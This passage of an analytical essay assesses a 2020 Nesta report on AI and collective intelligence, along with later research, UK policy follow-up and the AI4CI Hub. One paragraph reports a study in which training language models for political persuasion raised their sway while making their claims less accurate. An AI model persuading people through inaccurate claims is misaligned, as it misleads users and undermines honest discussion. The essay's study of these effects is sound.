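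Large language models could help groups reach agreement. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested a system that reads the opinions of a small group and drafts statements the whole group might accept. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts. The members then criticise the winning draft, and the system revises it. In experiments with 5,734 people in the UK, participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards. But the human mediators were other participants, so professionals might have done better.

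People may still not want to take part. In *Artificial Intelligence in deliberation* (2025), Jungherr and Rauchfleisch randomly assigned 1,850 people in Germany to read about public deliberation in which either AI or humans did tasks such as moderating. Those who read about AI were less willing to participate and expected a worse discussion. The effect was smaller among people who thought AI was good for society. The experiment measured expectations, and some sceptics might change their minds after using such a system. But if they don't join, the discussion will over-represent people who already like AI.

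An AI model that takes part in a discussion can also sway it. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports on 76,977 people in the UK who talked to 19 language models about political issues. Extra training for persuasion raised the models' effect on opinions by up to 51 per cent, and the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. These conversations were private rather than group discussions, but a council that offers every participant the same chatbot should still find out whether it shifts all their opinions in the same direction.

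### When everyone gets the same advice

Berditchevskaia and Baeck want crowds to be varied and independent, and they worry about automation bias. They don't connect the two points, although shared advice from an AI could undo the benefit of a crowd. The table illustrates this with invented numbers for the four people from the earlier example, whose errors largely cancelled out. The true value is still 100. In the second row, an AI wrongly answers 130 and everyone moves halfway towards it. In the third, the AI gives a much better answer of 104.

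| | Guesses | Average individual error | Group's mean | Group's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 80, 95, 110, 125 | 15 | 102.5 | 2.5 |
| AI answers 130 | 105, 112.5, 120, 127.5 | 16.25 | 116.25 | 16.25 |
| AI answers 104 | 92, 99.5, 107, 114.5 | 7.5 | 103.25 | 3.25 |

When people see the AI's wrong answer, the average individual error rises only slightly, but the group's error is more than six times as large because everyone now guesses too high. The good answer halves the average individual error but makes the group's mean a little worse, so an organiser who checked only the individuals would see an improvement and miss the group's loss of accuracy. The simplest protection is to collect people's own guesses before showing them the AI's.

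Experiments show that using the same AI can make people's ideas more alike. *ChatGPT decreases idea diversity in brainstorming* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2025) reanalysed earlier experiments in which some people had used ChatGPT to think of ideas. In one task, people had to invent a toy using a brick and a fan. Only 6 per cent of the ChatGPT group's ideas were unique, while all the ideas from people who worked without it were. Such a loss of variety would be serious for a city that wants a wide range of proposals from its residents, even if each proposal were better written.

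The evidence on estimates is more encouraging. In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2025) gave 991 people six forecasting questions and a language model to consult. People with a strong assistant were about a quarter more accurate than a control group whose weaker model gave no numerical forecasts, even when the researchers had instructed the strong assistant to be overconfident. The study found no consistent sign that the assistants harmed the crowd's combined forecast by making individual forecasts more alike. Six questions are too few to rule out that effect, and people could choose how much to use the assistant. Still, the results suggest that the harm in the halfway example, though possible, is not inevitable.

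### Who gets to take part

Berditchevskaia and Baeck hope that participation can counter some of AI's harms by opening public problem-solving to groups that technology companies and governments tend to overlook. They also warn that participation may end up "consolidating existing power hierarchies", and they don't say which outcome is more likely.

The answer depends partly on who takes part. In *Citizen Science as an Ecosystem of Engagement*, Allf, Cooper and colleagues (2022) surveyed 3,894 citizen science volunteers. Most had joined more than one project, and those who had were five times more likely than the general population to hold an advanced degree. That may not matter much for counting zebras, but it matters a great deal if the same sort of people decide how an algorithm should allocate housing.

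Nesta mentions the Data Justice Lab in Cardiff for its work on letting the public audit automated systems. The lab's *Automating Public Services* (2022), by Redden, Brand and colleagues, examines 61 automated systems that public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused or cancelled. Common reasons included agencies' own doubts about whether the systems worked, protests from civil society, critical journalism and legal action. The study covers only systems that were stopped, so it can't show how often public pressure succeeds. But much of the pressure came through courts, newspapers and campaigns, from people who hadn't been invited to take part. A consultation is a poor substitute for these channels if the agency can ignore the result.

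Invited participation is often weak in this way. For *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023), Delgado, Yang and colleagues reviewed published projects and interviewed 12 researchers and practitioners. They found that participants in most projects gave their preferences but rarely decided anything important, such as whether to build the system. Similarly, vTaiwan's results did not bind the government.

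One of the more ambitious attempts used Polis itself. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans what rules a chatbot should follow. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. A model that Anthropic trained on the resulting principles showed less bias across nine social categories than one trained on the company's own principles, and scored similarly in language and mathematics. The public's contribution improved the model, but the organisers chose whom to invite and how to turn the votes into principles, and Anthropic decided what to do with the outcome. When Anthropic released its Claude 3 models in March 2024, it said it had added one principle from this research, on respect for disability rights.

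## The recommendations, the reception and what followed, 2020 to 2026

Berditchevskaia and Baeck finished with a list of requests, most of them to the UK government and research funders. They were worried about an imbalance: the government had invested more than £1 billion in AI, collective intelligence received a fraction of that, and money for combining the two was rarer still. Nesta's *Recommendations*, the web version of the chapter, has six main proposals:

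- The government should put collective intelligence "at the core of all AI policy".
- When central government departments buy AI tools, they should require vendors to show that they used collective intelligence principles or methods.
- Local and central government should create testbeds, where public bodies and companies could try out combinations of AI and collective intelligence in real settings.
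- A major funder should be the first to put £10 million into the field.
- Public funders should devote at least 20 per cent of their support for AI projects to work that focuses on involving people or on social impact.
- Researchers should found an international journal.

The chapter also has a checklist for people who run projects. It begins and ends with the question of whether the project really needs AI. Another question is about the baseline for measuring any improvement, and Nesta's own case studies lack one.

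### Policy, procurement and the journal

The proposals on policy and procurement had little visible effect. The National AI Strategy of 2021 and the AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 concentrated on skills, computing power, data and wider use of AI. In June 2020 the Office for AI published guidelines for public bodies buying AI, but these included no requirement for vendors to show any use of collective intelligence. Nesta had also wanted this requirement in new rules on social value in government contracts. Those rules took effect in January 2021 and covered matters such as jobs, climate change and equal opportunity instead.

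Nesta had addressed many of its requests to particular offices, several of which no longer existed by the end of 2024. The government broke up the business department in 2023, the AI Council ended the same year, and the Office for AI became part of the science department in 2024.

No national programme of testbeds followed either, though the government did eventually build a tool Nesta might have wanted to test in one. Its in-house AI team made Consult, which sorts responses to public consultations into themes, and the Scottish Government first used it on a live consultation in 2025. Nesta had suggested using AI to make better use of citizens' contributions, but by 2025 language models had made this an obvious thing to try, and Consult has no clear link to the report.

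It is hard to say whether funders met the 20 per cent target, because Nesta's wording could mean a share of the money or of the projects, and almost any medical research has some social impact. *Artificial intelligence for collective intelligence* (Bullock, Ajmeri and colleagues, 2024) lists about £1 billion of government investments in AI between 2022 and 2024. Two of these fit Nesta's description well: £12 million for a research hub on collective intelligence and £31 million for Responsible AI UK. The latter's projects include one on giving the public a voice in how AI is designed and used (UKRI, *£12 million for UK projects to address rapid AI advances*). Together, the two investments make up about 4 per cent of the total. But roughly £725 million of the total was for computing hardware, including £500 million that a new government later withdrew. If the hardware is excluded and £26 million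 for AI in health and net zero is counted with the two programmes, the share rises to 25 per cent, which would meet the target.

SAGE and the Association for Computing Machinery launched the journal *Collective Intelligence* in 2022 in collaboration with Nesta, and Mulgan was one of the founding editors. Nesta deserves some of the credit, although its work with SAGE went back to the Centre's opening event and the idea for the journal may be older than the report. The journal covers much more than AI, including the collective behaviour of animals.

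### The £10 million and the AI4CI Hub

In 2020, Nesta named UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder of research, as a possible source of the £10 million. Four years later, one of UKRI's councils awarded £12 million to AI for Collective Intelligence, known as the AI4CI Hub. (The University of Exeter's *Exeter experts to play key role in new initiative* gives £12.8 million.) The Hub is one of nine AI research hubs that UKRI funded at about the same time. The University of Bristol leads it, with Bath, Cardiff, Exeter, Glasgow, Ulster and University College London. It started in February 2024 and has funding until January 2029, an average of about £2.4 million a year for the seven universities together.

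The clearest sign of the report's influence is the strategy proposed by Bullock, who directs the Hub, and his colleagues. They describe it as "proposed in response to the findings of a recent Nesta report", quote the line about the first funder to invest £10 million, and end by repeating Nesta's call for more organisations to experiment.

It doesn't show that Nesta persuaded the funder, though, because Bullock and colleagues submitted their paper in July 2024, five months after the Hub started. The Hub's full title, given in the University of Bath's *AI for Collective Intelligence (AI4CI)*, describes it as "A UKRI AI Research Hub for Real Data". That suggests that UKRI wanted applied AI research in general and that the researchers chose collective intelligence as their subject. AI4CI's *Stakeholder partners* lists Nesta as one of five core partners, so the Hub's praise is not entirely independent.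 The report probably helped the researchers make their case, but saying it created the Hub would overstate its role.

According to AI4CI's *UKRI Funds Groundbreaking AI Hub to Unlock Collective Intelligence* (2024), the research covers healthcare, pandemics, cities, finance and the environment, with two further themes on human-centred design and on infrastructure and governance. In each area, the researchers want to use machine learning to find patterns in data from a large population, then use software agents to turn those patterns into advice for individuals and public bodies.

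For diabetes, for example, the researchers would pool data from clinics and patients' own devices, using methods meant to keep each patient's identity private. Software would look for groups of patients whose illness develops similarly. An assistant on a patient's phone could then offer advice based on what had happened to similar people. The environmental researchers have a comparable plan for "climate avatars", chatbots that would explain climate data for the place where a user lives.

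This differs from what Berditchevskaia and Baeck mostly had in mind. Many of their examples involve people who take part knowingly, by sorting photographs, answering a farmer's question or voting on a budget. In the Hub's projects, people often contribute through data collected from them as patients, phone users or investors. Bullock and colleagues define collective intelligence so that the community includes devices, data and software as well as people. Most of their plans follow Nesta's pattern of machines working on data from people and sensors, and add an agent to advise each person.

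The Hub plans to involve people in design, for instance by developing healthcare assistants with patients whom services find hard to reach. But helping to design an app gives patients much less power than helping to decide how a health service spends its money.

Bullock and colleagues acknowledge that all machine learning "makes a gamble that the future will resemble the past", a problem Nesta calls dataset drift, and that whole populations can change their behaviour suddenly. They add that an agent usually serves its main user, even when its advice affects other people. For example, if an investment assistant tells its user to sell shares before a crash, the buyer bears the loss. In a footnote, they admit that the word "guidance" can recall earlier attempts to nudge the public that tended to disempower people.

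The results so far are mainly academic papers. AI4CI lists about twenty up to the end of 2025. Six are about financial markets or sports betting, and 18 of the Hub's 40 listed partners are also in finance. Other papers deal with smartwatches for young adults with type 1 diabetes, the automatic recognition of natural habitats, and fairness among software agents. A paper on forecasting hospital bed occupancy followed in November 2026. These are useful subjects, but few of the papers test whether a group of people solved a problem better with AI than without it.

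The Hub also has a £1 million fund for smaller projects. The first four, listed in AI4CI's *Rapid Response Funded Projects* (2025), include an attempt to predict flare-ups of lung disease using data from 50,000 app users and 900 smartwatch wearers. The project closest to Nesta's interest in group decisions, led by Evangelos Pournaras at the University of Leeds, is redesigning how reviewers choose which research to fund, with new rules for combining their preferences.

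### A quiet reception

Outside the Hub, the report seems to have attracted notices and citations but no substantial independent review from scholars or civic-technology groups. The timing can't have helped, since the UK entered its first pandemic lockdown the month the report was published.

The Living Library, the New York-based GovLab's digest of writing on innovation in government, reprinted part of Nesta's introduction without comment. *Reflections on Nesta’s event* (2021), a post on the independent blog Informing Choices, responds to Nesta's ideas but is about an event held the year after the report. Its writer found the behaviour required of people more striking than the discussion of AI.

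Much of the other attention came from Nesta itself. Next Generation Internet (NGI), a European Commission programme, published *When mind meets machine*, an account of a workshop in Helsinki where participants asked for funding to bring AI and collective intelligence specialists together. Nesta ran the workshop, with Baeck and Berditchevskaia as speakers. It almost certainly took place in September 2019, before the report came out, so the request may have influenced the report's recommendations but can't have been a response to them. NGI also published a version of Nesta's *Building a better future internet*, which uses examples from the report to argue for a more democratic and trustworthy internet. Berditchevskaia wrote it with the Nesta employee who handled public affairs for an NGI project.

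Baeck gave evidence to the House of Lords Select Committee on Democracy and Digital Technologies on 10 March 2020, but the transcript, *Corrected oral evidence* (2020), shows that he mentioned neither the report nor AI. He talked about digital democracy in Paris, Madrid and Taiwan, and argued that online participation works best alongside in-person meetings. He also warned that Madrid's platform, long considered the field's best example, had collapsed after a change of government because people associated it with one political movement.

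When the chair asked for a single recommendation, Baeck chose a national centre to collect evidence on what works. Without one, he said, "we just have anecdotal stories and nice case studies". He was talking about digital democracy, but much of the evidence in the report he had just written also consisted of anecdotes and case studies.

### Mapping the research

Nesta next turned to academic research. In *The research frontier*, Berditchevskaia and her colleagues said that the projects they had studied showed little variety or imagination in their use of AI, and that most used it to process large quantities of text or images. They wondered whether research had the same weakness.

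Nesta's *Is AI causing collective intelligence research to become less diverse?* reports a search of Microsoft Academic Graph, a database of more than 236 million documents, for work published between 2000 and 2020. The researchers found 34,233 publications on collective intelligence without AI and 4,887 that involved both, so about one in eight collective intelligence publications dealt with AI. They also collected 806,334 publications on AI alone for comparison.

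Research combining AI and collective intelligence was growing quickly, especially in companies, but it came mostly from computer science. Collective intelligence research without AI drew on a broader range of disciplines, though computer science's share had grown there too, while the shares of sociology and political science had shrunk. Since 2008 the combined field had moved towards crowdsourcing and machine learning, and from 2015 towards deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. Berditchevskaia and her co-author Konstantinos Stathoulopoulos feared that researchers were starting to treat people as suppliers of labels for machines. They also found that specialists in AI and in collective intelligence rarely published in the same places. Only one conference and one journal were among the 20 most common outlets for all three groups of publications.

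The data aren't enough to answer the question in the title. They show that the mix of disciplines changed while AI was growing, but not that AI caused the change. Computer scientists might have started publishing more about crowds, for example. The database also lacked information on funding, which could have helped explain the trend, and some records didn't name the journal or conference. The researchers relied on the database's subject labels, so they could easily have missed a sociologist who studied crowds but used a different term for the topic. A version of the study appeared in the first issue of *Collective Intelligence* in 2022. Its data end before ChatGPT's release, so they are of little use for describing the field today.

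### An experiment in delegation

The Centre's grants produced more direct evidence. Nesta's *Combining Crowds and Machines*, published in June 2020, reports on the first round of experiments they funded. In Hong Kong, volunteers who could see how much leftover bread each bakery had, and plan their own routes, rescued four times as much food. Another team found that paying online workers more did not reliably improve their labelling of disaster data, and sometimes made it less accurate.

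The experiment that Nesta put first tested whether people cooperate better when software acts for them. Researchers at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel used a game that resembles climate change, in which everyone benefits if the group avoids a disaster but each person would like the others to pay. It has these rules:

1. Each of six players starts with 40 units of money.
2. In each of ten rounds, a player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a common pot.
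3. If the pot reaches 120 units by the end, everyone keeps what they have left.
4. If it doesn't, there is a 90 per cent chance that everyone loses everything.

If all six players give 2 units every round, the pot reaches 120 and each keeps 20. A player who gives nothing keeps 40 if the other five make up the difference by giving 24 each, which leaves them with 16. But if nobody gives anything, each player has only a one in ten chance of keeping 40, which averages 4 units.

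Some participants played for themselves. Others chose one of five simple agents to play for them. Three of these agents always gave a fixed amount (0, 2 or 4 units), and two reacted to what the rest of the group had given. A third set of participants wrote the rules for their own agents. Some groups mixed people with agents taken from successful groups. Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues report the full results in *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (2022).

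| Players | Number of groups | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|
| People | 12 | 67% |
| Agents that people chose | 15 | 87% |
| Agents that people customised | 8 | 87.5% |
| People and agents together | 16 | 69% |

Nesta summed this up as "To make better decisions, delegate to AI", which is too strong. The numbers are small: 8 of the 12 human groups succeeded, compared with 13 of the 15 that chose agents. Fisher's exact test, a standard check for small samples, gives a p-value of about 0.36 for that difference, so it could easily be chance. The human groups also seem to come from an earlier experiment by members of the team, which makes the comparison less secure. (Nesta's own report gives their success rate as 64 per cent.)

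The agents also weren't AI in the sense most readers would expect, because they followed a few fixed rules and didn't learn. If delegation did help, it was probably because people had to commit in advance and couldn't change course when they became greedy or felt cheated. Fernández Domingos and colleagues suggest this, and cite earlier research in which people who only wrote down their moves beforehand behaved as fairly as those who programmed an agent. A binding written plan might therefore work as well as software. The results from the mixed groups also support the commitment explanation, because adding cooperative agents to a group of people who could still change their minds made almost no difference.

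Of the 89 participants who answered a survey after choosing an agent, 75 per cent said they would not delegate again, as did 65 per cent of the 48 who had customised one. Payoffs also varied more when people delegated than when they played for themselves, so the gains may have been shared less equally. Members of the team returned to the question of delegation after the grant ended, in *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2025).

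### The Centre's later work

After 2020 the Centre moved towards involving people in designing AI. In 2021 it worked with the Red Cross on two tools for humanitarian crises. One predicted which relief supplies households in Nepal would need most urgently after a disaster. The other let volunteers in Cameroon check rumours about COVID-19 by text message and get advice on answering them. That year Berditchevskaia and two colleagues also published a guide to participatory AI that distinguished consulting people about a system from creating it with them.

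More recently the Centre has studied public attitudes through what it calls AI social readiness. Members of the public learn about a particular AI tool for public services, discuss it, and say whether they would accept it and on what conditions. This belongs to the report's fifth interaction type, people improving and checking AI. Asking about a particular tool is more practical than asking about AI in general, because the answer can depend greatly on what the tool does and who checks its output. The participants only give advice, and the public body decides whether to use the tool.

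Collective intelligence is no longer one of Nesta's main goals in its own right. Nesta has since adopted a ten-year strategy with three missions: a fairer start for children, healthier lives and a sustainable future. In August 2026 its website still listed Berditchevskaia as the Centre's principal researcher and Baeck as its director. Biographical notes like these often go out of date, and Baeck's describes his work in the past tense, so he has probably left that role.
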